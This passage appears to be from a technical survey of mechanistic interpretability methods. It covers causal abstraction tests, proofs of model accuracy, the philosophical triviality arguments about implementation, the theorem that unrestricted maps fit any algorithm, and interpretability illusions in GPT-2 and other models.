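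The second network copies x1 into h1 and x2 into h2, and outputs 1 when both are 1. The description has a variable for h1 but takes x2 from the input and leaves out h2. It passes the causal abstraction test because swapping h1 always has the predicted effect. Scrubbing gives h2 a random value because the description leaves it out, which makes the output wrong a quarter of the time if the bits are random. Adding h2 to the description fixes this.

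Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that both methods usually compare only outputs. Neither directly checks that the network's intermediate values match those in the description.

### Checking every step

Palumbo and colleagues base their own test on abstract interpretation. For each step, α reads a high-level value from the activations, and γ turns such a value back into typical activations. They then ask two questions about each step:

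- **Equivalence:** does reading the network's result with α give the value that the description predicts?
- **Replaceability:** if the description carries out the step and γ writes the result into the network, does the final answer stay the same?

The axioms apply both questions to each step alone and to all the steps so far, because small errors can add up. For a single step, the first question is whether the commuting condition holds. Abstract interpretation normally requires this condition to hold for every input, but these axioms only limit how often it fails on a random input.

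Their main example is a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems with 99.76% accuracy. Each problem is a list of ten clauses such as "x0 or not x1", and the network must determine whether some assignment of true and false to five variables satisfies all ten clauses. In their interpretation, the first layer reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer evaluate the 32 possible assignments, and the network outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active.

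The 34 neurons have two descriptions, one simple and one detailed. In the simple description, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list works. The detailed description uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The table gives upper limits, with 95% confidence, on the error rate of each step alone.

| Step | Intermediate value is wrong | Replacing the step changes the answer |
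|---|---|---|
| Read the clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Try assignments (detailed) | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Try assignments (simple) | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Combine the results | 0.4% | 0.4% |

A test of outputs alone would favour the simple version, even though that version is wrong about the neurons much more often. The low rates in the last column also depend on γ inserting unusually strong activations. Without such strong activations, replacing the neurons changed the answer in 24.9% of cases for the detailed version and 13.5% for the simple one.

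The results also depend on which values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues tested an earlier interpretation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The interpretation passed every test when they counted intermediate values with the same later effects as equal. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the second step failed every time. The first criterion is close to the "black box" abstraction, which groups states by their eventual output, and they acknowledge that it limits what the equivalence tests can show about the internal process.

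### Proofs that use an interpretation

A proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by giving larger numbers more attention and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a number by 1 makes its share of attention about 3.4 times larger.

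Gross and colleagues used this understanding to shorten proofs that a network is accurate. Running the network on all 16.8 million inputs gives its exact accuracy but takes a long time. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the other sequences too. Even shorter proofs use the way attention depends on the size of the numbers. Each proof assumes the worst case for any detail it skips.

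| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a crude estimate of one path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

A wrong interpretation can weaken such a guarantee but cannot make it false. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was usually stronger when the network fitted the interpretation more closely. A strong guarantee from a short proof is therefore evidence that the interpretation is right, but a weak guarantee may only mean that nobody has found a better proof.

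The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated. Attention depends on a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the whole product was accurate. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the estimated error became orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) proves how one type of layer that earlier studies had left unexplained carries out modular addition. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove claims about circuits, which are parts of a network that are enough to produce some behaviour. Like Xiang and Shao, they bound the difference between two networks' outputs over a continuous range of inputs, here using a program called a verifier.

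On four image tasks, 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by sampling stayed within the allowed error over the whole range. All the circuits found with the verifier did, by construction, and they were slightly larger. For handwritten digits, they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, but finding one took about ten minutes instead of 0.3 seconds. The method works only for small networks, because verifiers cannot yet handle the largest ones.

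Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can look minimal when it is not. Suppose the output combines several parts with XOR, which returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The first part is x2, and the second and third are both x1. Together these three give x2, and removing any one of them breaks the circuit. But the second and third can be removed together, because the first part alone gives x2. If adding parts can never break a working circuit, removing unneeded parts one at a time avoids this problem.

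### Predicting what the activations should look like

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the data instead of an algorithm. A belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer assigns to the hidden states of a process. In the changed weather chain, suppose we know that it rained on Monday and are told only that each later day was "bad". The probability that the latest day was snowy goes from 0 to 0.29 to 0.40. We can calculate these numbers before looking inside any network.

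Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from small processes of this kind and found that a linear function of the activations recovered the belief states, even when the predicted values formed a fractal. This test is closest to closure, because a belief state contains everything that the past reveals about the future. But it only decodes the belief states from the activations, so it does not show that the network uses them. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) say in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that research on the geometry of activations in general has rarely shown that the geometry plays a causal role.

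### How Llama adds months

Feucht and colleagues studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". The model represents the months as a circle, so it might count six steps around the circle from August, or it might add 8 and 6 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February.

They first used DAS to find where the model stores the starting item, the number to add and the result. For each task, they trained on 3,584 pairs of correctly answered prompts and tested on 512. The first two columns give the IIA just before one part of layer 18, and the last gives it just after.

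| Task | Starting item | Number to add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

These scores suggest where the calculation happens but are consistent with both explanations. To tell the explanations apart, Feucht and colleagues copied activations between tasks. Copying from a question about months into an addition problem made the model output the full sum, such as 14 instead of 2, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. A position on a circle of 12 months could not distinguish 14 from 2, so this supports the addition explanation. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months also tended to produce "February".

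The circle was easy to find at the position of the month's name. At the final position, where the model combines its inputs, it did not appear reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the calculation in layer 18. The addition depends mainly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that part of the layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while keeping only those 28 reduced accuracy to 86%.

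The evidence for weekdays is weaker. The results fitted only after Feucht and colleagues numbered Monday as 5 in one experiment and Saturday as 0 in another, and they admit that they do not understand the model's numbering. The weekday test pairs must also have mostly recombined prompts from the training data, because the model answered only about 70 of the 98 prompts correctly, which gives about 4,900 possible pairs.

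### Finding where a description fails

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for the inputs on which a description works. They connect two inputs if swapping between them succeeds in both directions. They then search for large groups ("buckets") in which at least 98% of pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict a new input's bucket.

One test used a language model trained to compute "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each of the three is true or false. The claim that a certain location stores the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. This is close to what we would expect if the location stored only o3. A swap would then fail only when o3 is false in the source and "o1 and o2" differs between the two inputs. If o1, o2 and o3 are each true half the time, this happens in 0.5 × 0.375 ≈ 19% of pairs, giving an expected IIA of 81%.

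Swaps between inputs with the same o4 never fail on this account, and the buckets did divide the inputs by o4. Applying the method again to o4 revealed o1. Li and colleagues concluded that the model computes "(o1 and o2) or o3" rather than the equivalent "(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)".

They also tested whether Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, another language model, finds a fact in a list of ten by its position. Swaps worked well for the first three positions and the last, but poorly for those in between. A classifier using the model's internal features picked out a set of new inputs on which IIA was 98%.

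But a high score within a bucket can be trivial. In a third test, Li and colleagues looked for where Llama-3.1-8B stores the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was only 14.3%, but about 98% within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within another of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that did nothing would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the location does not represent language in general.

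### What a score of 90% leaves open

Suppose DAS finds a location for B1 in an equality network, with an IIA of 90% on 512 new pairs. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 87% to 93%. The score also depends on which cases are common. If the base and source have the same B1 in 90% of the pairs, a swap that does nothing also scores 90%.

The failures could be spread evenly, or they could all involve stars, in which case the description might be perfect for every other shape and useless for stars. We also can't infer what happens when we change both B1 and B2 from their separate scores. If the layer has leftover dimensions, changing both can put the network in a state that neither test covered.

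Even if an algorithm scores 100%, a different algorithm could score just as well. How likely this is depends on how much freedom we allow in the map between the network and the algorithm.

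## Does every network implement every algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted?

Almost every network implements every algorithm for the task it performs if the map is unrestricted. Sutter and colleagues proved this for neural networks in 2025. Philosophers had already argued for decades about a similar result, which seemed to imply that a rock can run any program.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

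Hilary Putnam gave the best-known version of the argument in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He aimed it at computational functionalism, the view that a system has a mind if it runs the right kind of program. If a rock runs every program, then either rocks have minds or the view is wrong. Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's construction in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* and tries to repair the definition of implementation it relies on.

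Putnam's example uses an automaton with two states, but the method works equally well with three. Suppose an automaton has no inputs and cycles from A to B to C and back to A, taking one step a minute. We watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam argues that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because it constantly receives radiation from some natural clock. We can therefore let s1 be the set of physical states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on, and no two of these sets overlap. The abstraction map then labels them in order:

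| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Automaton | A | B | C | A | B | C | A |

Under this map, A means "s1, s4 or s7", B means "s2 or s5", and C means "s3 or s6". The commuting condition holds for every step the rock takes during these seven minutes. The same method works for any automaton without inputs and any object that never repeats a state.

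In 1990, John Searle similarly claimed that a wall, under the right interpretation, would be running the word processor WordStar. He concluded that computational descriptions depend on the observer. Shagrir (2012) explains in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that both arguments threaten to make computational views of the mind trivial.

### Counterfactuals

Chalmers objects that Putnam's map covers only what the rock happened to do. If the weather had changed at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state outside all seven sets, and the map would not have matched that state to any state of the automaton. The map also leaves out any part of the automaton that the run doesn't visit. Suppose the automaton has two more states, D and E, which alternate if the machine starts in either. A real implementation would go from D to E if we put it in D, but no state of the rock corresponds to D.

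Chalmers therefore requires every transition of the automaton to have a reliable counterpart in the physical system. Whenever the system is in a state that counts as D, no matter how it got there, it must then move to one that counts as E. This requirement rules out Putnam's original construction. It also answers Searle, because a wall almost certainly lacks the required transitions. An observer may still choose among several descriptions of a system, but each description is objectively correct or incorrect.

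The requirement turns out to be easy to meet for automata without inputs. Chalmers shows that a system needs only two parts:

- a **clock**, which reliably passes through a series of different states, and
- a **dial**, which stays wherever we set it.

We label the successive clock states A, B, C, A and so on when the dial is at 1, and D, E, D and so on when it is at 2. Every transition is reliable under this labelling, including those that never occur in a given run. Most physical objects probably contain something that can serve as a clock and something that can serve as a dial.

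Inputs make the problem harder because the next state must depend on what the system receives, but a memory of all past inputs is enough to solve this. Chalmers shows that a system with a dial and such a memory implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. For example, if a device outputs 0 whatever number it receives, then adding a dial and a memory makes it also implement an automaton that checks whether each number is prime and outputs 0 either way. A history variable played the same role as this memory in the refinement proof for the counter of 1s.

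### Separate parts

Chalmers concludes that the problem comes from treating each state as a single unit. He proposes instead the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components, each with its own rule for changing. To implement one, a physical system must have a distinct region for each component, and the rules must hold for every combination of the components' values.

This rules out mapping the circuit's variables to a memory of the inputs. Suppose the counter of 1s keeps a list of its inputs, and we let the first two entries stand for B1 (whether the first pair matches) and the last two for B2 (whether the second pair matches). In the XNOR circuit, changing B2 alone reverses the answer. Changing the last two entries of the list doesn't change the counter's answer, which depends on the count, not the list.

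The regions have to be distinct for the requirement to rule anything out. Otherwise, we could define each component's value as a function of the whole system's state, and any implementation of the single-unit automaton would count as an implementation of the one with parts. But Chalmers admits that the condition may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves data around, so one variable can occupy different places at different times.

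A loophole also remains for a system with three parts, in which every part records the complete previous state of all three, plus the latest input. Each part then contains enough information to determine what state any component of any automaton should be in, so we can label the part's states accordingly. The parts triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original size. Chalmers takes some comfort in the fact that no such system could exist in practice, but still thinks a good definition should exclude it. One suggestion is to require a uniform mechanism behind each transition, though Chalmers leaves open how to make this precise.

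### A definition based on bisimulation

Scheutz (2001), in *Computational versus Causal Complexity*, proposes a formal definition of implementation that does not distinguish bisimilar systems, even when their structures differ. For example, it treats the four-state counter and the two-state switch as the same when only parity is visible. Scheutz concludes that a system's causal complexity is distinct from its computational complexity, and finds the consequences for functionalism unclear.

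Requiring a bisimulation blocks Putnam's original map, because every step available from a state must have a matching step from the related state, even if a particular run never takes it. But a bisimulation need not preserve an algorithm's separate parts, so the counter of 1s and the XNOR circuit still count as the same when only the final answer is visible.

### The theorem for neural networks

Causal abstraction tests interventions and keeps the parts separate, so it seems to combine the strengths of these repairs. But researchers usually recode a network's activations before dividing them into parts, and Sutter and colleagues proved that the problem returns if the recoding can be any invertible function.

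Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. **Countable inputs.** We could list the possible inputs one by one, as we can with all finite strings of text or all images of a given size.
2. **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. **Reachable outputs.** For every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations makes the network give that output, without a tie.
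4. **Enough room.** The network has a neuron for each variable of the algorithm, in layers that respect the order of the computation, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. **Right answers.** The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a constructive abstraction of the network after some recoding of each layer. This holds for all interchange interventions, including those that copy a value from a run that was itself intervened on.

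The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory when a model has a large vocabulary, but earlier work suggests this is rare in practice. Small networks may break the assumptions more easily. For instance, the hand-built XNOR network loses information in its first hidden layer, where the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce (0, 0).

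### How the proof works

The proof builds the recoding one layer at a time. For a layer that has to contain both B1 and B2, it goes as follows:

1. Assign one coordinate to B1 and another to B2, and leave at least one unassigned.
2. Recode the activations that occur naturally so that every coordinate, on its own, identifies the whole set of activations. This is possible because there are only countably many natural activations, but uncountably many real numbers to use as labels.
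3. Since no information is lost, each coordinate now identifies the input. The abstraction map for B1 can therefore take its coordinate, look up the input and compute B1 from it. B2 works the same way.
4. Consider a swap that copies B1's coordinate from another run. The coordinates now refer to different inputs, so no ordinary run produces this combination, and we are free to choose which activations it decodes to.
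5. Compute the answer that the algorithm would give for this combination. Then choose some unused activations from which the rest of the network gives the same answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because the network is continuous, there is a whole region of them, so we never run out.

The unassigned coordinate carries the information that later layers need. A final step extends the recoding to the remaining activations while keeping it invertible.

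Suppose a network solves the XNOR task without losing information. The task has only 16 inputs, so we can number them by reading each input's four bits as a binary number. The base input 1, 1, 0, 1 is number 13, and the source input 1, 0, 0, 0 is number 8.

| Run | Coordinate for B1 | Coordinate for B2 | Unassigned coordinate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 13 | 13 | 13 | no |
| Source | 8 | 8 | 8 | no |
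| Base, with B1 from the source | 8 | 13 | 13 | must be yes |

The first pair differs in input 8 and the second in input 13, so B1 and B2 are both 0 and the circuit outputs "yes". We therefore decode the combination 8, 13, 13 to any unused activations that make the network output "yes". The network passes the test, but we found the answer by running the circuit ourselves. In effect, the recoding is a lookup table, and the network only turns each entry into an output.

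This construction resembles Chalmers's loophole, in which every part records the state of the whole system. The parts in Chalmers's version soon become too large to exist, but nothing has to grow in this one because a single real number with unlimited precision can hold all the information.

The theorem still applies if we require counterfactuals and separate parts but let the parts be defined through an arbitrary recoding. It does not apply under Chalmers's requirement that the parts be distinct physical regions, because each new coordinate may depend on every neuron in the layer. But requiring distinct groups of neurons would also exclude the trained equality network, where researchers could find the two comparisons only after a rotation.

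### Learning the maps in practice

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map on several networks: one that left the neurons unchanged, one that rotated or reflected the activations, and one that passed them through a reversible neural network, whose layers can be inverted exactly. They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on interventions not used for training.

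The network trained on the hierarchical equality task had three layers of 16 neurons. With linear maps, the algorithm that makes both comparisons fitted the early layers much better than the third, as in the original experiments with distributed alignment search. This suggested that the network stores the comparisons in its early layers. The difference between layers disappeared when the maps were reversible networks, because the algorithm then fitted all three almost perfectly. Reversible networks also reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

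None of the maps worked for the algorithm that stores the first object itself and does everything else in a single step. Its IIA stayed near 50%, which is chance, even though the trained network seems to keep the necessary information, since no two inputs in samples of 1.28 million produced the same activations. The reversible network fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy but reached at most 55% when trained on 1.28 million. It apparently had enough capacity to memorise a short list, but not the full lookup table.

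The trained network also makes that table hard to build. In its third layer, the closest two inputs that agreed on both comparisons were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest two that disagreed on at least one were 0.015 apart. For the raw inputs, these distances were 0.085 and 0.16. The network had nearly merged inputs that were equivalent for its task, so a map had to magnify tiny differences to recover the first object. A reversible network of limited size, used as the map, can therefore reveal something about how a trained network organises information, although the theorem's unlimited maps cannot.

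Another experiment compared two algorithms for the same task when the researchers knew the right answer. The task involves three pairs of objects and can be written in two ways:

- **And-Or-And:** (the first and second pairs match) or (the second and third pairs match).
- **And-Or:** the second pair matches, and so does the first or the third.

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first version's intermediate values in its second layer, and another to store the second version's intermediate values there. The table gives the approximate IIA in that layer.

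| Network trained to use | Linear map, And-Or-And | Linear map, And-Or | Reversible network, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | 100% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| And-Or | 65% | 100% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the algorithm that each network had learned, while the reversible networks fitted both algorithms about equally well.

### Language models that cannot do the task

The most striking results come from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm records in its one internal variable whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name.

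The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million did not. Yet with reversible networks as maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of about 100% for all four sizes before training, when the weights were still random. The two smaller models had a lower IIA after training.

The theorem doesn't cover these results because it assumes that the network solves the task. The equality experiments also fall outside it because their objects are vectors of real numbers, which we cannot list one by one.

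A network that fails the task cannot have the algorithm as an abstraction. If we recode its activations and then reverse the recoding without swapping anything, we get the original activations back, so the network gives its usual wrong answers. IIA counts only runs with a swap, in which the map can supply activations that lead to the right answer. A network can therefore have perfect IIA and still perform poorly on ordinary inputs, so researchers should always report both results.

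The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. A reversible network with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, but reversible networks with one or two layers did so only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only for the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

Of five versions of this model trained from different random starting points, one never learned the task. Another learned it, but Sutter and colleagues could not find a good map for it, probably because they had not tuned the map's training well enough.

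### Control without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and describe it as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments. They still think that unrestricted implementation is a coherent minimal notion, because it gives us control. For any change to a high-level variable, some operation on the network produces the result that the algorithm predicts. These operations are also modular, so we can change one variable and leave the others as they were. On an account of causation based entirely on manipulation and control, unrestricted implementation seems to lack nothing.

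They compare the theorem with results that scientists usually welcome, such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. In those results, too, we infer an internal structure from successful behaviour without restricting how we map one onto the other. On this reading, the proof gives a method for controlling a network through any algorithm we like.

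In their view, the minimal notion does not provide an explanation. They argue, in the case of the recoded XNOR circuit, that a good explanation should help us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. An algorithm does this only if new inputs activate its variables in the right way, which is unlikely if those variables are unrelated to how the system works.

This reply fits what Sutter and colleagues write about their theorem. They say it does not guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs, and they call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. For example, if we add a new kind of object to the XNOR task, the lookup table has no entries for it, and we cannot infer them from the existing ones. The theorem therefore establishes what the minimal notion requires but meets none of the requirements for explanation.

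But the same remark weakens the claim about control. To build the map, we need complete information about the network's activations, and we must run the algorithm ourselves to fill in the answers. The map does let us control the network, but this control depends very little on the algorithm, because we could do just as well by choosing an output and inserting activations that produce it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard may also overstate how hard such maps are to find. They write that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them, but among the equality algorithms, those networks failed to learn a map only for the one that stores the first object.

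Under the minimal notion, "this network implements this algorithm" means only that the network gives the right answers, is large enough and preserves the necessary information. This use of "implements" is consistent, but most researchers mean more than that when they report finding an algorithm inside a network. Anyone who uses the minimal notion therefore has to state separately what kind of map they found and how well it works on new inputs.

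### Ways to limit the map

Most philosophers who have responded to Putnam and Searle accept that a completely free mapping would undermine the computational theory of mind, according to *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, which lists twelve of them. They disagree about which restriction to add. For neural networks, there are five main candidate restrictions.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable numbers, however many inputs there are, so it has little room to store a lookup table. Later parts of a system can also easily use information that is linearly encoded, though nothing guarantees that a network encodes every variable this way. Sutter and colleagues say their results make linear maps look like the right choice for the Pythia model, but admit that they cannot formally justify this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes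 scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can partly learn the task. The theorem therefore no longer applies when only linear maps are allowed, but false positives can still occur.

A more flexible approach is to allow any map but penalise complicated ones. This idea comes from research on probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Powerful probes can memorise the answers, so researchers proposed measuring how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels, or counting the bits needed to describe the probe and its remaining errors.

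The same count would show how complex the map in the proof is. With 16 inputs and three coordinates, there are 16³ = 4,096 combinations, and only 16 occur naturally, so the table needs 4,080 further entries. With 100 kinds of object, there are 10²⁴ combinations. Penalizing this complexity does not rule out non-linear encodings in advance. But it is hard to decide how much extra complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and Sutter and colleagues note that researchers on probes never settled this. Comparing trained and untrained networks may help. For the Pythia model, the complexity needed for a perfect score fell during training, and that change is more informative than any single score.

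We could instead limit how much computation the map performs. A forum post, *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, points out that Putnam's method lets us "implement" any program on the list 1, 2, 3 and so on, by matching each number to a step of the program. This mapping is just a list of the program's steps, so all the computation happens in constructing it. The post argues that some mappings are different, because computer scientists often translate one problem into another without solving either. A limit on computation would therefore reject a map that has to run the algorithm but accept a translation that takes little computation.

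Requiring the map to take less computation than the algorithm works best for long computations. The XNOR circuit has only three gates, while rotating 16 activations takes up to 256 multiplications. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude even the rotation that revealed the two comparisons in the trained network.

Other proposals require the parts that carry the variables to be natural in some sense, for example by being physical regions or by already representing something. Chalmers doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states can rule out trivial mappings. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that such a restriction can't be justified by manipulation and control alone, since even very unnatural maps allow both. They suggest looking for variables that are native to how the system works and learns, and expect the right restriction to vary between brains and artificial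 networks, and from task to task. This is a sensible aim, but it requires an independent way to tell whether a variable is native.

We can test the map on new inputs. This doesn't require knowing in advance how the network encodes information, and it directly checks whether the map works on inputs it wasn't fitted to, which a lookup table can't do. But the result can depend on how different the new inputs are. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test sets shared no sentences but used the same names, and the maps for random networks passed. Sutter and colleagues then repeated the test on the largest model with entirely different names, and could not find a map that worked for the random network. For the trained network, the reversible map still gave a perfect score, and the linear map did reasonably well.

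That comparison is the best evidence in these experiments that a powerful map can reflect something the network has learned, but it covers only one model, one layer and one kind of new input. A map that works for new names might still fail for longer sentences or for a story with three people, so a claim about the algorithm should be limited to the kinds of input tested.

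## Can a restricted mapping still give a false or non-unique answer?

Yes, even if we allow only rotations, distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a direction that passes an intervention test although the network does not normally use it. Several directions, or several algorithms, can also pass the same test. Testing on new inputs showed that some unrestricted maps relied on lookup tables, but it does not reveal the problems in the main examples below.

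### Switching on a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has three hidden neurons. On an input x, their values are (x, 0, x), and the output is

0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3 = x.

The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first also holds x, but nothing reads it. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on every input.

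Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying h3 from the source gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. We could instead copy only the component along the direction that weights h1 and h2 equally. The two runs differ along this direction because the disconnected neuron, h1, differs, but the swap raises both h1 and h2 by 2, which activates the dormant neuron, h2. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

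Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model GPT-2 Small. They used the task from the Pythia experiments, in which the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that parts of GPT-2's layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that parts of later layers use this signal to copy the other name.

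They used DAS to look for this signal in the residual stream after layer 8 (the running total through which layers pass information on) and in layer 8's MLP (its block of ordinary neurons), which the earlier work had found unimportant for the task. In the table, a shift of 0% means that the model's preference between the names did not change. A shift above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average, which is the intended effect of the swap.

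| Copied from the source | MLP: shift | MLP: answers flipped | Residual stream: shift | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that the layer's output weights ignore eliminates most of the direction's effect, and copying the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The test sentences used new names and templates, so the MLP result is not simple memorisation. DAS found an even stronger direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

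Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP may instead contain two real signals that normally cancel. In the small network, copying the sum of h1 and h2 adds 4 to the output, and copying their difference subtracts 4. They consider this interpretation less likely for GPT-2, partly because of the random-weights result. Their argument also implies that almost any MLP between two communicating parts should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

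### Is it really an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a genuine representation will often overlap with directions that later weights map to zero, because nothing in training prevents it.

Their example is h3 in the small network. Part of that direction has no effect, since lowering h2 by 1 and raising h3 by 2 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that removing this part makes copying from 5 to 1 give 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the neuron that obviously carries the signal.

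The calculation shortens the remaining direction. Makelov and colleagues patch along it at full length, which gives an output of 5, so h3 passes. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the failure worse, but it actually removes the failure. The supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5. The check gives the same result for both because this network has a single output, so only one combination of its hidden neurons affects the output. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the comparison is more informative there.

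Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The model solves the task 91.6% of the time, so they interpret flipping 4.2% of answers as a "failure to find any relevant structure". They also point out that a 50% shift can mean very little. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name halves but its answer stays the same.

Their own experiments give a reason not to dismiss low scores, though, because they show that a component can matter without being able to flip the answer alone. No single attention head in layer 8 scored above 0% either, but leaving out head 6 or head 10 reduced the combined score the most.

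Makelov and colleagues also reported illusory directions for facts, such as one that changes the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it need not represent anything more general than "return the source's answer". This seems right, but the objection does not apply to the experiment with names.

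The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither a direction's strong effect on the output nor its overlap with ignored directions establishes whether the network normally uses it. The remaining disagreement is about which parts of a network to take as given. Makelov and colleagues agree that rotating the small network would swap the roles of the "illusory" and "faithful" directions. But in GPT-2, a similar recoding would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, and they think the boundaries between such components are meaningful.

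### When a part does more than the whole

In both columns of the GPT-2 results, copying one learned direction shifts the answer more than copying the whole state does. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. If we divide a state into directions at right angles to each other, the effects of copying each one add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together shift the answer the opposite way.

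The sum is exact in the small network because the network is linear. Copying from 5 to 1 along h3 adds 4 to the output, copying along the sum of h1 and h2 adds another 4, and copying along their difference subtracts 4. The total is 4, the same change as copying all three neurons. But copying along a direction with weights of about 0.44, 0.55 and 0.71 adds 8.3. A training method that rewards larger effects will select this direction over h3, although the network itself never produces so large a change.

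DAS usually trains on a loss that rewards larger effects. On movie reviews in the model Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the direction DAS learned in the last state before the output had 3.0 times the effect of replacing the whole input. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole input removed most of the excess across fourteen models. We therefore can't treat a larger effect as stronger evidence for a direction. An excess does not prove that a direction is false, though, since the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has one too.

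### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* describes a failure that can occur without an ignored or dormant direction. We start with a language model that correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. We add a neuron with no outgoing weights that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The outputs stay the same, but a linear map can now make it look as if gender controls the verb.

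Suppose each state is a pair (gender, number), and the model outputs "are" when the number value is above 0.5 and "is" when it is below −0.5. "The man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1). We choose a map under which a swap copies the source's gender value and adds 1.5 times the change in gender to the number value.

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Model's verb | Verb if gender decided |
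|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (1, 2) | are | are |
| woman | man | (−1, −4) | is | is |
| man | man | (−1, −1) | is | is |
| woman | woman | (1, −1) | is | are |

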